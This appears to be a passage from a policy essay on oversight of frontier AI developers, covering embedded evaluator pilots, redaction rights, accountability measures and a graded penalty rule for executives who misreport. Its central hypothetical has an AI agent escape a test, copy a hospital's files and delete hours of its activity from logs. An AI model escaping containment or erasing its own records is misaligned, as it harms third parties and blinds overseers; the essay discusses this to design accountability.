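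Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides whether to grant their requests for further access, and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders have no other way to examine.

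The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is an improvement on 2023, when the outside directors relied on Altman, a few of his executives and a memo full of screenshots. If a chief executive told the committee that a model's safety tests had gone well, its members could compare that with a report the chief executive had not written, and they would learn about any problem even if the public did not.

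Under Apollo's agreement, its evaluators can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. The rule lets OpenAI choose which remarks to stand behind, but it is also useful for a candor test, because an attested comment becomes a statement by the company, and a supervisor can ask who approved it.

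*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that within three weeks Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. The narrower scope could leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models might act against users or whether safeguards would catch them, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026). It is difficult to say who is right without the agreed scope in writing. But the dispute is public only because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work, a right that *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls an essential part of the pilot.

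### Other ways to get the truth

Evaluators aren't the only alternative to disqualification, and redaction rights affect each option differently:

| Measure | What it adds | What redaction rights do to it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Outsiders who can follow up what they find | The public may get conclusions without the evidence, though METR can criticize the cuts |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Independent checks within an agreed scope | The public learns less, especially about internal models, but a board committee gets Transluce's full findings |
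| Whistleblower protection | Someone who knows what the supervisor should ask for | Little, if the law lets staff show a regulator the full document |
| A statement signed by a named executive | A person who has to answer for the report | The signer can blame the redactions unless the signature covers the full version |
| A fine on the company | A cost for misleading reports | Little, if the regulator can demand the full text |

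Whistleblowers are particularly useful because they can report problems that an evaluator might not think to ask about, such as a test that an engineer watched go wrong. But engineers may know only their own part of the work, and few people will risk a well-paid career to report a suspicion.

Signed statements work best alongside the other measures. Chief executives of listed companies have to certify their companies' published accounts, and a frontier developer's chief executive could do the same for its risk reports. They would certify that the full version was accurate to the best of their knowledge, and that omissions did not make the public version misleading. In the Anthropic case, the second certification would have made someone compare "not yet by a factor of 2" with the private wording before the report came out.

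Fines on the company are the easiest penalty to impose and probably the least effective. Shareholders pay them, the current maximum in California is small for a large developer, and the executive who misled the regulator can still write the next report.

A legislature could also demand the documents itself. Mowshowitz backed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see the evidence METR had to leave out. That could be useful now, while no specialist AI regulator exists. But lawmakers could leak the evidence, and a televised hearing is a bad place to decide whether someone lied.

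None of these measures removes an executive who keeps deceiving everyone despite them. Disqualification is easiest to justify as a last resort, and using it that way requires a rule about when it applies.

### One incident report under a graded rule

Suppose a law requires frontier developers to tell a regulator within three days when an AI agent escapes from a test. An agent gets out on Monday. On Wednesday the chief executive signs a report stating that the agent was loose for three hours and reached no outside systems. It was actually loose for nineteen hours and copied files from a hospital. The regulator is using the report to decide whether to halt the company's training, so the mistake is material whatever caused it.

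In an honest version of the story, the agent deleted sixteen hours of its own activity from two separate logs. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehavior, so this is plausible. The security team compared the logs, the chief executive asked how sure they were, and everyone believed the answer. They corrected the report as soon as the hospital called.

Now suppose the agent altered only one log, and the chief executive signs the report before the team has checked the other log, without mentioning that the check is unfinished. On Friday an engineer finds the missing hours, and the chief executive tells the regulator that afternoon, before the hospital has noticed anything or the regulator has decided about the training. The original report was careless, but the correction came in time to be useful.

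In a worse version, the engineer emails the second log to the chief executive before the report goes out, but the chief executive never opens the email. The regulator lets training continue, and the hospital discovers the theft two weeks later.

Finally, suppose the chief executive reads the second log on Wednesday morning, tells the team to leave it out, and signs the report. That is deliberate misrepresentation, and omitting any mention of the hospital or the missing hours would be no better.

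A graded rule could treat the four cases like this:

| Conduct | Who finds the facts | Response | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The regulator's technical staff | A corrected report and more secure logs | The company can dispute the new account within the agency |
| Prompt correction | The regulator's technical staff | A private warning that expires after two years | Review by an official who had no part in the case |
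| Careless omission | Investigators, with a separate panel to decide | A fine on the company, public censure and a second signature on reports for a year | A full rehearing by an independent tribunal |
| Deliberate concealment | An independent tribunal, after the regulator brings a case | Disqualification for up to five years from running a frontier developer or controlling its safety reports | An appeals court |

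The penalties are only illustrative, but harsher ones should come with stronger protections. Correcting a log doesn't require a tribunal, but an executive who could lose a career should see the evidence, question the witnesses and have the case decided by people who did not investigate it. The regulator should also have to prove deliberate concealment by clear and convincing evidence, an American standard that is stricter than the balance of probabilities. That would let some guilty executives keep their jobs, but it would also make the power to disqualify much less useful to a government that wanted to remove an innocent one.

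The tribunal must see the unredacted documents, and so must the executive's lawyers, if necessary under a secrecy order. Otherwise the company could hide evidence that its chief executive lied, or the regulator could withhold proof that the executive told the truth. If there is urgent danger, a judge could temporarily give someone else control of the safety reports without removing the chief executive.

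The right penalty for recklessness is less clear. Suppose the chief executive read the engineer's email warning that three hours was probably too low, and signed anyway, hoping the figure was right. British regulators can ban someone for that, as they did Jes Staley. For AI executives, a tribunal could reasonably impose a shorter ban that covers only the control of safety reports, and reserve the broader ban for people who knew the truth and hid it.

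A regulator applying the rule should also accept an uncertain answer. In the version where the team had checked only one log, the chief executive could have written, "Three hours, according to the one log we have checked so far." That report would have been candid even though the figure was wrong.

A case that Anthropic disclosed itself would be harder to judge. According to The Next Web, the company's August risk report revealed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but how much depends on when its executives found out and whether they told any supervisor before August. An investigator would also check what the February risk report said about the filters, since they were still not running on those chats when Anthropic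 published it.
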